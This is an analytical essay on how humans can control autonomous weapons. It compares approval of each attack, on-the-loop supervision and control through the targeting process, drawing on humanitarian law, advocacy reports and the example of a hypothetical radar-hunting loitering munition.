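# Human control of autonomous weapons: approving each attack, supervising the weapon, or controlling the whole targeting process

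## Autonomous weapons and the question of what humans control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly that wording in 2012, and Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes it as a frequently used definition in a field that has never agreed on one. The definition describes what the weapon does but doesn't specify its technology. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence, and some writers even count landmines. Most of the current worry is still about AI, because machine learning could let weapons operate in open, changing surroundings and attack individual people.

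People load an autonomous weapon beforehand with a target profile, which describes the target in terms that a sensor can measure, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radio signal. The weapon strikes when its sensors register something that fits the profile. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) see the core problem as the fact that the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where, because something in the surroundings triggers the attack.

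In a hypothetical mission, a commander sends a loitering weapon over a defined area for up to six hours to find and destroy air-defence radars. The weapon is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. Its receiver picks up radar signals, its software compares them with a stored library, and when a signal matches, the aircraft dives on the source. At launch, the commander knows the type of target and the limits on area and time, but may not know which radar the weapon will strike or who will be near it. Loitering weapons with autonomous modes already exist.

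### Drones and decision-support software

A remotely piloted drone may look like an autonomous weapon from the ground, but a human decides whether it attacks. Its crew sits elsewhere, watches the camera feed, chooses the target and releases the weapon. The crew needs a working communication link, which is one reason militaries want autonomy. A weapon that needs no constant link can operate where the enemy jams signals or where the delay on the link is too long.

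Decision-support systems are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. This software filters intelligence, predicts enemy movements, or proposes and ranks targets, but leaves the decision to attack to humans. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by their role in targeting decisions. An autonomous weapon takes a general decision that humans made in advance, such as to destroy radars of a certain type, and applies it to a particular radar. A decision-support system only informs the human who makes the particular decision. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian object as a target, the strike therefore follows unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software leads to a strike only if someone believes the output and acts on it.

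The same hardware can be an autonomous weapon in one mode and not in another. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Whether a Patriot battery is an autonomous weapon at a given time therefore depends on its settings and its orders.

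### The loop

The most common terms for these differences describe the human's position relative to a "loop". Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* (2012), quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), sorts weapons into three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets but delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction. Someone still has to activate an out-of-the-loop weapon, so in practice the phrase means that nobody approves or supervises the attack after activation. On-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons both count as autonomous weapons under the definition given above, since neither needs a further human act to strike.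 The radar-hunting aircraft could belong to any of the three groups, depending on how its users configure it.

The phrase "human in the loop", now used to reassure people about human judgement, comes from control engineering. A loop there is a circuit in which a sensor measures something, a controller works out a correction, an actuator applies it, and the sensor measures the result. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched old technical publications for the phrase and found its first clear printed use in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory. The early uses clustered around missile fire control. The human in them was a component, and one that was hard to model mathematically because people change their behaviour to suit the task. In 1954, Birmingham and Taylor advised that designers should, wherever practicable, ask no more of the operator, mathematically, than of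 a simple amplifier.

Thomas Sheridan's work on remotely controlled undersea machines in the late 1970s is closer to what people mean today. Sheridan described "supervisory control", in which a machine with its own sensors, computer and actuators runs by itself for short periods in restricted conditions. A person at a distance monitors the machine and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues think the diagram of this arrangement may be one of the earliest to show a human in such a loop (*Humanwashing*, 2026).

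They also think that the picture is misleading when people apply it to decisions. In Sheridan's machine, information flows from the sensors to the human, and instructions flow back to the actuators. Software that helps people decide draws on many different sources, and its outputs do not normally return to them, so there is no loop. Wilson and colleagues add that the everyday phrase "keep me in the loop" means only "keep me informed". Someone who receives a video feed from the radar hunter but cannot stop the weapon is in the loop in this everyday sense but has no control over it.

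The objection about the missing circuit applies more to decision-support software than to the weapon itself, because a loitering aircraft has sensors and actuators, and an operator with a data link can send it instructions. With both the software and the weapon, people can confuse being informed with being in control.

A more serious objection for weapons comes from DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, who argues that nobody can say where the loop begins and ends. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. If the process is driving the car, the driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop. If the process is only managing speed and distance, the same driver doing the same things is on the loop. Likewise, the commander who launches the radar hunter is in the loop if it covers the whole mission, but out of it if it covers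 only the choice of a particular radar. People define the loop both ways. DiNapoli cites James Baker, for whom a human is always in the loop because humans write the code and choose to deploy the machine, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of it.

DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of human control. An operator who understands the situation and one who presses a button whenever a light comes on are equally "in the loop". The terms also draw attention to the person at the controls and away from the people who designed and tested the system. The three labels are still clear enough if they refer only to the time between the weapon finding a target and striking it. They distinguish whether a human must act, may act, or does nothing during that time, but they don't establish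 whether that is the period that matters.

### Three rules of the law of war

Much of the argument about control concerns how people can obey international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war. Three of its rules come up repeatedly.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. They must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality means that they may not launch an attack that they should expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two possible. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, and they must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

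For the radar hunter, distinction is partly a technical matter, since the software has to tell a military air-defence radar from one that guides civilian airliners. Proportionality is harder to assess because the radar's signal doesn't show whether the set stands in an empty field or beside a block of flats, and the military advantage of destroying it depends on what else is happening in the campaign that day. The rule of precautions requires somebody to find these things out as far as is feasible. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes case-by-case human judgement that machines could hardly replicate.

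All three rules apply to an "attack", which in law is an act of violence against the adversary. How much action counts as one attack is disputed, and the answer matters for how the rules apply.

### Meaningful human control, over what?

Campaigners, and later many governments, gave the name "meaningful human control" to the demand that human control over force be substantial. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, derive it from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. The second premise sets a standard for the quality of control, which the loop vocabulary lacks.

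The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, but without agreement on what it meant. At least 27 states spoke about human control at a United Nations meeting of experts in 2015, up from nine the year before. Roff and Moyes regard the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the content still needs to be defined, and Musco Eklund concluded four years later that the concept was not yet defined well enough to support regulation. Governments are still arguing, and A News reported that they extended their treaty talks by two years in November 2026.

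Roff and Moyes ask the important question about the concept: "Meaningful human control over what?" There are at least four possible answers.

- The weapon. People control it if it behaves predictably and reliably, stays within the limits they set, and can be switched off.
- The critical functions, meaning the selection and attacking of targets. On this view a machine may fly, navigate and search as it likes, so long as humans control those two steps.
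- The individual attack. This was the choice of Article 36, the British campaign group that Moyes helped to run. An attack in this sense is more than the moment of firing: it has a target, surroundings and foreseeable consequences, and it may include several strikes on several objects.
- The targeting process, the cycle in which a military sets objectives, develops and approves targets, assigns weapons, carries out attacks and assesses them. An autonomous weapon operates only in the phase of carrying out attacks.

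Writers switch between these without noticing. Human Rights Watch and IHRC first equate meaningful human control with control over the critical functions and then, a few lines later, ask for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". A person can have one kind of control without the other. Suppose an operator confirms every signal match before the radar hunter dives but doesn't know what surrounds the radar. That operator controls a critical function but lacks the information to judge the attack. Now suppose a commander has studied one radar site, cleared it for attack, and sends the aircraft to find and hit whatever transmits there. The commander has judged the attack with some care, but the machine makes the final selection.

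Specialists have disagreed for a decade about whether humans should control each attack or the whole targeting process. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Red Cross's record of an expert meeting in Versoix, Switzerland, includes a contribution by Moyes on control over individual attacks, followed by one by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof on control in the targeting process.

What humans control is also a separate question from who controls it and when, and much confusion comes from treating the three as one. "In the loop" combines an answer to each, since it means that an operator controls a strike just before it happens. But a planner can also shape an attack the day before, and an engineer can fix how the weapon will respond to a weak signal years before anyone thinks of that attack. Two people may agree that the attack is the thing to control and still disagree about whether the decision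 must come at the moment of the strike or can come at launch. Boulanin and colleagues accordingly take these questions one at a time, and they add the question of how humans exercise control. People can restrict the weapon itself (its targets, area and hours), restrict its surroundings, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians, or supervise it and intervene. The six-hour limit on the radar hunter is a restriction on the weapon itself, and it works even if nobody is watching.

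Three answers dominate the debate, and each would place different requirements on that mission. If a human must approve each attack, the aircraft has to report every radar it finds and wait for approval from an operator who knows enough about that radar and its surroundings. If supervision is enough, the aircraft may dive on its own, but someone has to watch it throughout its flight, over a working link, with the time and the means to stop it. If control belongs to the whole targeting process, nobody needs to approve or watch the dive. Instead, planners and commanders must set the area, the hours, the permitted radar types and the acceptable risk to civilians before launch, and engineers and testers must have established that the aircraft will keep to these limits.

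## Approval of each attack by an informed human

The demand for human control over each attack took its present form in April 2013, as a criticism of British policy. Ministers had told parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and judged it "only a small technical step" to a drone that fires on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal if the software properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that setting some parameters for a mission, which somebody always does, is not enough control. The group asked for control over individual attacks, with three requirements: operators and planners must have adequate information, an operator must start the attack by a positive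 action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) takes a stricter position, proposing a treaty under which nobody may take human life without an "informed and considered human decision" in "each and every use of force". Asaro is a philosopher and a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics. The Stop Killer Robots campaign, which Article 36 helped to found, called on governments in *Box I* (2025), a statement to the United Nations expert group, to reject "the automation of killing", keep meaningful human control and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but did not specify an approval before every strike.

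### What the human needs to know

An operator who fires whenever a light comes on approves every attack without controlling any. This example goes back at least to Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) compares such an operator with a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers to find the target, but knows how the missile behaves, what else is in the sky and why this aircraft is probably hostile, and uses that knowledge to judge whether to fire. A human can therefore rely on a machine's information and still control the attack, provided they understand enough to reject what the machine proposes.

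The person approving an attack first needs to understand the target, including what else the weapon might mistake for it. Article 36 (2014) gives the example of sensor-fused weapons, which search a small area for heat patterns such as that of a tank engine and fire at the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match. Human targets are even harder to identify. A civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, and Asaro discusses the Red Cross's three tests for this: whether the act would do enough harm, whether it would cause the harm directly, and whether the person means it to help one side against the other. The third test depends on the person's intention, which no sensor measures.

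The operator also has to know the surroundings and what the weapon will do to them. A large explosive charge that scatters fragments threatens people whom a narrow projectile would miss. Article 36 (2016) argued that knowledge of the surroundings gets worse as the weapon operates over a larger area and for longer, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change. This holds only when comparing places of similar complexity, since a large stretch of sea may be easier to know than a few streets.

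People also need time to think. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey (2018) drew on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. When people reason automatically, they build a story from whatever is in view. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, when looking around would show that the man is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Deliberate reasoning can catch the mistake, but stress and hurry easily disrupt it.

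How much knowledge is enough? In 2014 ICRAC, which Sharkey chairs, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly stopping the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. They proposed three components of meaningful human control instead:

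1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Sharkey kept the word "full" in 2018, but the weaker standard is easier to defend, because a rule that nearly all past warfare would have broken can't show what is new about autonomy. Article 36 admits, however, that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient information. For the radar-hunting weapon, a reasonable minimum might be a recent picture of the site, the basis for the signal match, the blast radius, and a few minutes to consider them.

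### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines and gave a verdict on each level.

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack. This could be acceptable if the human has the time and attention to consider each one. A ranked list is risky, because people may simply take the top entry.
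3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. This is unacceptable, because people come to trust the program and stop looking for contrary evidence.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it. This is unacceptable, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, and the hurry leaves no room for doubt.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement. This is unacceptable.

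Level 3 fails Sharkey's test, even though it is what most people mean by a human in the loop. A weapon that hunts radars would fail even if it reported each radar and waited for a human to approve the attack. Asaro is less strict. He warns that a badly trained person who approves targets from a stream on a screen may be "no better than an automaton", but he blames the lack of time, training and information, all of which a military could supply.

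Asaro's position seems better. A list with one entry is hard to distinguish from a single proposal, so the difference between levels 2 and 3 cannot matter much. Human staff also propose targets to commanders, and a commander who properly questions a proposal still makes the decision. A later section covers experiments on automation bias, which test whether operators question a machine's proposals. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) modified the scale and used it to build a scheme in which the required level depends on the mission.

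### Three arguments for deciding attack by attack

Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue for requiring meaningful human control because it helps people comply with the law, makes someone accountable, and protects human dignity. The same three concerns appear in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots that Human Rights Watch (2026) published in November. But the concerns support different conclusions, and only one of them is specifically about attacks.

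The legal argument is the most developed. Article 36 bases it on Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on attacks. (The group takes its name from the treaty's article on reviewing new weapons.)

1. The law of war addresses humans. A machine that compares heat patterns with a stored profile is carrying out a process that a human expects to fit the law.
2. The law requires judgements about attacks. Each must have a specific military objective that offers a military advantage at the time, and "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify the target, weigh the expected civilian harm and be ready to cancel.
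3. The relevant circumstances differ from one attack to the next.
4. A human must therefore judge each attack in its own circumstances, with enough control over the weapon to act on that judgement.

This argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at recognising targets, so one common reply doesn't answer it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that critics who say autonomous weapons can't reliably distinguish civilians have misunderstood the rule of distinction and define the weapons too broadly. Article 36 could accept all of that and still insist that a human must make the judgement.

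The argument's weakness is that it establishes who must judge and what they must judge, but not when. The treaty refers to people who "plan" an attack as well as those who decide on it. Similarly, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) holds that humans must determine the lawfulness of attacks they plan, decide upon or execute. A commander who studies one radar site and launches ten minutes later has judged that attack, even though nobody approves the weapon's final dive. The argument requires a fresh approval only if the circumstances may have changed too much in the meantime. Article 36 also conceded in 2013 that existing law doesn't explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack, which is why it wanted a new treaty.

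The argument from accountability is that somebody must be able to answer for each killing, and people can answer fully only for what they knowingly decided. If a weapon selects its own target, and especially if it malfunctions and selects the wrong one, perhaps nobody decided on that killing, so a human should have to decide on each. The claim that nobody decided is doubtful, because someone chose to launch the weapon. Others can hold a commander to account for sending a poorly tested weapon over a crowded town. Requiring approval does give investigators a named person to start with. But Asaro points out that we hold people less responsible for decisions they make in a rush or without the relevant facts. Someone who approves an attack under those conditions does not bear much responsibility for it, so the argument supports giving people enough time and information to decide more strongly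 than it supports requiring approval as such.

According to the argument from dignity, killing someone is legitimate only if a person has considered the value of the target's life. A machine can only match patterns and calculate, so a human must make the decision. Asaro holds that this remains true even if a machine makes measurably fewer mistakes. In his view, if a program is better than soldiers at recognising civilians, soldiers should use it for advice.

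Amanda Sharkey (2018) also opposes such weapons, but doubts that the dignity argument is enough on its own, because the concept of dignity is ambiguous and other weapons compromise it too. Artillery crews who shell a position, for example, do not consider each person in it. *Crimes of Dispassion* defends the charge of dehumanisation and extends it to the people who do the killing, whose moral restraint, it argues, weakens as killing becomes authorised and routine. That concern could apply equally to an operator who approves strikes all day. The dignity argument also hardly applies to an attack on an unmanned radar. It supports the campaign's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people better than it supports a rule requiring human approval of every attack.

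### How much is one attack?

The rule requires a human judgement for each attack, so its strictness depends on how much activity counts as one attack. Jonathan Kwik, whose work the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) summarises, gives the example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon twice in a day. At noon it fires seven shots at the four tanks of a platoon, and at three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. Counting shots gives thirteen attacks, counting targets gives eight, and counting activations gives two. Kwik groups strikes by their closeness in time and space and counts five, presumably one for the platoon and one for each tank on the routes.

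One approval for the radar hunter could likewise cover a single radar, a cluster of radars at one air base, or everything that transmits in the area for six hours. In the third case, the commander approves "the attack" by setting the area, the hours and the permitted radar types, which is the same as control through planning.

Article 36 foresaw this and regards it as the main danger, because treating many strikes as one unit can hide unlawful ones. Suppose the six-hour sweep destroys ten radars. Nine stand in empty country and matter a great deal to the campaign, while the tenth is nearly worthless and stands beside a block of flats. The civilian harm may look modest compared with the advantage gained from the whole sweep, but a commander who had to judge the tenth strike separately would have to refuse it. Article 36 adds that national legal reviews of new weapons can't solve the problem,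 because the weapons may stretch the concept that the reviewers apply.

Roff and Moyes therefore place the judgement at the tactical level, the level of particular engagements. They don't count orders from commanders who run a campaign or set its strategy as control over an attack, and they don't allow a weapon to move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to. But they don't specify how far apart the objects struck in a single attack may be or how long the attack may last.

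Article 36 gives a partial answer with the example of a weapon that strikes several armoured vehicles. If the vehicles are together in an area that the commander knows, treating them as one attack seems reasonable. As they spread out, the commander knows less about each one's surroundings and eventually can no longer make a legal judgement about them all. This limits the size of an attack to what a human can assess. It would exclude the six-hour sweep in most places and allow the cluster at the air base. But the limit can move, since a commander with constant aerial surveillance could claim to know a much larger area. Article 36 says that the law alone does not determine where this limit lies.

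Defining "attack" narrowly also has a drawback. Kwik notes that treating every shot as an attack could rule out autonomous weapons entirely, while treating every activation as one attack lets a weapon act extensively on the basis of a single judgement.

### Control before and after the attack

Roff and Moyes describe three layers of control, although people who want control over the whole targeting process sometimes accuse this camp of looking only at the moment of firing. Before a conflict, people design, buy and test weapons and train the users. They also have to specify where a weapon may be used, because one that behaves predictably in a desert may not do so in a city. During the conflict, a commander uses that guidance to weigh the weapon's likely effects against the risks in a particular place. Afterwards, investigators and courts hold people to account, and the prospect of this affects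 how designers and commanders behave beforehand.

The layers depend on one another. A commander can't predict what a badly tested weapon will do, however carefully the commander studies the site. Roff and Moyes even allow a timely intervention to come from another system instead of a human when events move too fast. Unlike the process camp, they hold that good design and planning make a sound judgement about an attack possible but cannot replace it. Horowitz and Scharre, whose third component also covers design, testing and training, leave open whether design and planning can replace that judgement. They ask whether control belongs with the commander who orders a particular attack, the one who sets the rules of engagement, or the people who design the weapon.

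### The military cost of waiting

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that requiring a positive act from the operator defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon. Militaries want such weapons partly because they can quickly perform tasks that humans do slowly and sometimes badly. If a human must decide before each strike, the weapon is little different from today's remotely piloted drones.

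Asaro replies that much of the advantage survives. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, and software can search, recognise and recommend without authority to fire. Militaries sometimes value the human check themselves. Britain's Brimstone missile could search for armoured vehicles on its own, but Article 36 reports that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a human to monitor each strike until impact. The British added mechanisms for humans to oversee the final choice of target.

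Trabucco's own opening scenario also supports requiring human approval for each attack. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. It fires while the operator is still deliberating, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco uses the scenario to draw attention to the designers and planners, who presumably allowed the drone to fire without an answer. But if the drone had needed the operator's approval, it would not have fired while the operator was deliberating.

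The reply is weaker when there is no time to ask a human or no communications link. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Humans supervise these systems but do not press a button for each target. Asaro would let treaty negotiators consider exemptions for such borderline cases. The radar-hunting weapon in jammed airspace is a harder case because it is offensive and jamming is one of the main reasons for giving it autonomy. Article 36's reading would still let a commander launch it without a link at a single site that staff had just examined, but Asaro's would not let it attack the radar.

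## Supervision with the power to stop the weapon

Unlike a weapon that needs approval for each attack, a weapon with a human on the loop goes ahead with an attack if its supervisor is distracted or can't decide. Noel Sharkey objects to time-limited vetoes for this reason, which is also the argument for using them to defend a ship.

A warship's defensive gun illustrates the sequence:

1. The crew choose the sector to defend, set the criteria for a threat, such as speed and heading, and switch the gun to automatic.
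2. The radar detects an object and tracks it.
3. Software classifies the object by comparing its movement with the criteria.
4. If the object counts as a threat, the gun aims and fires once it is in range.
5. The system checks whether the object is still coming, then fires again or turns to the next one.

From the second step onwards, a supervisor watches the tracks on a display. The supervisor can forbid fire at one track, order the whole system to hold fire, or switch it off, but no step requires the supervisor to act.

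### Veto and intervention after failure

Supervision covers two powers. With a veto, the supervisor can stop a particular attack before the weapon uses any force. With intervention after failure, the supervisor can stop a weapon that has already attacked something it shouldn't have, so that it does no further harm. If the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, only a veto can save that airliner.

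Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, mostly considers intervention after failure. Supervisors may not realise that a system is failing until it has failed, so the human is a fail-safe who can limit the damage but not always prevent it. The Red Cross sets a higher standard in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which says that supervision of the critical functions may be meaningful only if the operator has time to override or deactivate the weapon before it fires at a target. It suggests designing weapons so that they always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene.

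The American definition covers stopping an engagement either before the first shot or after it. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This wording sets the limit by the amount of damage and implies that some damage is acceptable. A gun that hits one friendly aircraft before its crew can stop it might still qualify, depending on who decides what is acceptable.

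The definition also concerns the weapon's design. It requires that operators be able to stop the weapon, but not that somebody watch it throughout an attack. A military can use a weapon more cautiously than its design requires. For example, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage a target, which puts the operator in the loop.

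### The defensive systems

Militaries developed this kind of control mainly for defence against missiles, rockets and aircraft. Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that protects a warship at close range, usually as the last line of defence. Patriot batteries launch missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles much farther away. Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets and shells. Its software predicts where each one will land, so the battery can avoid wasting interceptors on those headed for open ground. Writers usually count Iron Dome among the supervised systems, although accounts differ on whether its crews approve each launch.

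*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx, Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. The ICRC cites a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 systems with autonomy in some part of targeting, 49 of which could select and attack targets without human intervention. Almost all the autonomous weapons in use had a supervisor who could intervene in real time, and in many cases the supervisor could also verify the target before the attack.

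One argument for supervising these weapons instead of approving each shot is speed. Several missiles can arrive within a minute, and a crew that has to approve every interception may run out of time. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, gives ship self-defence as an example of a task that can go worse with a human in the loop than without one. Delay is also more dangerous in defence than in attack, because people on the ship may die if a defensive gun fires too late, while the user of an offensive weapon has usually lost only an opportunity.

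The targets are also fairly predictable. Few civilian objects fly low and very fast towards a warship, and a missile is a military object whatever its surroundings. The ICRC adds that militaries mostly use these systems at sea or around bases, activate the autonomous modes for limited periods, and keep most of the weapons in a fixed place. The crew can therefore decide in advance much of what an operator would otherwise judge in seconds. But aircraft are harder to identify than missiles, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

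Supervision also lets people concentrate on doubtful cases. An operator who must approve every interception has to spend time on obvious missiles too, while a supervisor can leave those to the software and examine a track that looks wrong, perhaps because it is climbing or slowing down. This is probably the best argument for supervision as a form of control and not merely as a concession to speed, because it could lead to better decisions about the doubtful cases.

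### How much time the supervisor has

Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second is detected 15 kilometres from a ship, which gives it 50 seconds to arrive. If the software needs 10 seconds to classify the missile, and the ship must fire at least 5 seconds before impact to intercept it, a human has 35 seconds to decide. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose five missiles arrive together, the software classifies them all at once, and one person has 35 seconds to deal with them in turn. If the person must approve each attack, they have 7 seconds per missile, which is enough time to press a button, but they would have trouble checking each track first. Under supervision, the weapon would engage all five without waiting for approval, and the person could spend most of the 35 seconds on a single suspicious track.

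The margin shrinks quickly as the missiles get faster. At 600 metres per second they arrive in 25 seconds, which leaves 10 seconds for all five, or 2 seconds for each. At 900 metres per second they arrive in about 17 seconds, which leaves less than 2 seconds for all five. A missile that flies at the original speed but stays below the radar horizon until it is 5 kilometres away leaves as little time as one flying at 900 metres per second.

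The supervisor has the full 35 seconds to veto an attack only if the weapon holds its fire. If it fires as soon as it has classified the missile, the supervisor has only the 10 seconds of classification and must object before the software has reached a result. But holding fire uses up time in which the ship could have fired a second interceptor if the first one missed, so designers have to trade time for a veto against further chances to hit the target. Some interceptors, unlike rounds from a gun, can be ordered to abort in flight, which gives the supervisor a little more time.

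In practice, the time supervisors have to intervene is closer to that in the faster examples. According to ARI, Aegis and Patriot engagements take seconds, and their supervisors have only a few seconds to act. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, concludes that neither approval nor supervision really works when time is so short. It describes Patriot, the automatic mode of Aegis and close-in guns as weapons for which a human only "starts the loop".

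That objection is strong against the veto, because a supervisor can act on an earlier suspicion in two or three seconds but can hardly investigate a new one. It is weaker against intervention after a failure, because a crew that could not prevent the first wrong shot may still be able to prevent the tenth.

### What happens before the stop takes effect

Suppose a weapon fires every 4 seconds and has begun to treat friendly aircraft as hostile. Its supervisor takes 12 seconds to notice the first wrong engagement, understand it and stop the weapon. The weapon fires again at 4, 8 and 12 seconds, the last time just as the stop takes effect. If all of these engagements are wrong, the weapon has attacked four friendly aircraft even though the intervention worked as intended. A supervisor who stopped the weapon in 6 seconds would have limited the total to two.

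Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a human corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its destructiveness, surroundings, speed of attack, ammunition and range, and on how long the correction takes. A slow weapon with little ammunition may be safe enough even with a fairly slow supervisor. If the weapon is very fast, the power to stop it may make little difference in practice. In Scharre's comparison, a driver who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic has only an illusion of control, whereas a brake in a slow car with an attentive driver adds real safety.

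The number of wrong engagements can rise when many weapons run the same software, because a flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every copy. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. If ten copies of the weapon in the example failed together and one command could stop them all, they would make 30 further wrong engagements in the same 12 seconds. They would make more if the supervisor had to stop them one by one.

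Supervisors may also hesitate to stop a weapon that protects them, because switching off a gun during a missile attack leaves the ship undefended. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), which concerns automated systems in general, contrasts temporary interruptions with emergency stops, which people tend to avoid because restarting is slow and costly. Its example of a temporary interruption is a lorry's brake assistant that would switch itself on again after a set interval and signal that it had done so. A comparable control on a gun might block fire at one track or in one sector for 20 seconds while the rest of the defence kept working. Supervisors would probably use it more readily than a switch that turned everything off.

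### When supervision is control

According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a way to intervene, through either a communication link or physical controls. Awareness has to include some visible sign that the weapon is failing. A fourth condition is that the effect can still be stopped when the command arrives. If any of the four is missing, the supervisor does not control the weapon.

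- **A working link.** A crew member beside a gun can use a switch. Someone supervising a distant aircraft needs a connection that carries information one way and commands the other.
- **A visible sign of failure.** A display that shows a confident but wrong classification gives the supervisor no reason to object.
- **Enough time.** The supervisor must be able to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs, or at least before most of it does.
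- **An effect that can still be stopped.** A command is useless once the shell has left the barrel, unless it prevents the next shot.

Of these, the sign of failure is the easiest to overlook, because a supervisor with a good link and plenty of time can still be looking at the wrong thing. Scharre's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A repair tag hid the light showing that an emergency cooling valve was closed, and the light for a second valve, which had stuck open, did not work. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators took eight minutes to discover the first problem and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the second. Swarms could pose a similar difficulty. According to the War on the Rocks article on human control, a human can hardly interpret the behaviour of hundreds of drones that share information and change course in response.

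The weapon must also have somewhere safe to go, or a safe way to disarm itself, after the supervisor cancels its attack. The ICRC points out that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and that an immediate interruption can sometimes be more dangerous than waiting.

These conditions can change from one minute to the next. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat that its owner can adjust by smartphone. The owner supervises the thermostat while looking at the phone and is out of the loop the rest of the time. Similarly, the operator of a weapon designed for on-the-loop control can be out of the loop for part of its mission.

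### The radar hunter loses its link

With a good link, a supervisor could control the radar-hunting aircraft fairly well. The aircraft reports a match and sends a picture of the site, and the supervisor can forbid the attack. If the dive takes 30 seconds, a supervisor who needs 12 seconds to react can still order the aircraft to break off, assuming its design allows this.

But if all that is possible, the user could usually require approval instead. The aircraft can circle for another minute while a human studies the picture, and Scharre notes that a drone could send the data for such a decision over a fairly low-bandwidth link. A delay may lose the target, because radar crews switch off their sets to avoid attack. But the radar itself is not about to hit anyone on the attacker's side, so the need for speed, which justifies an automatic gun on a ship, is a much weaker argument here.

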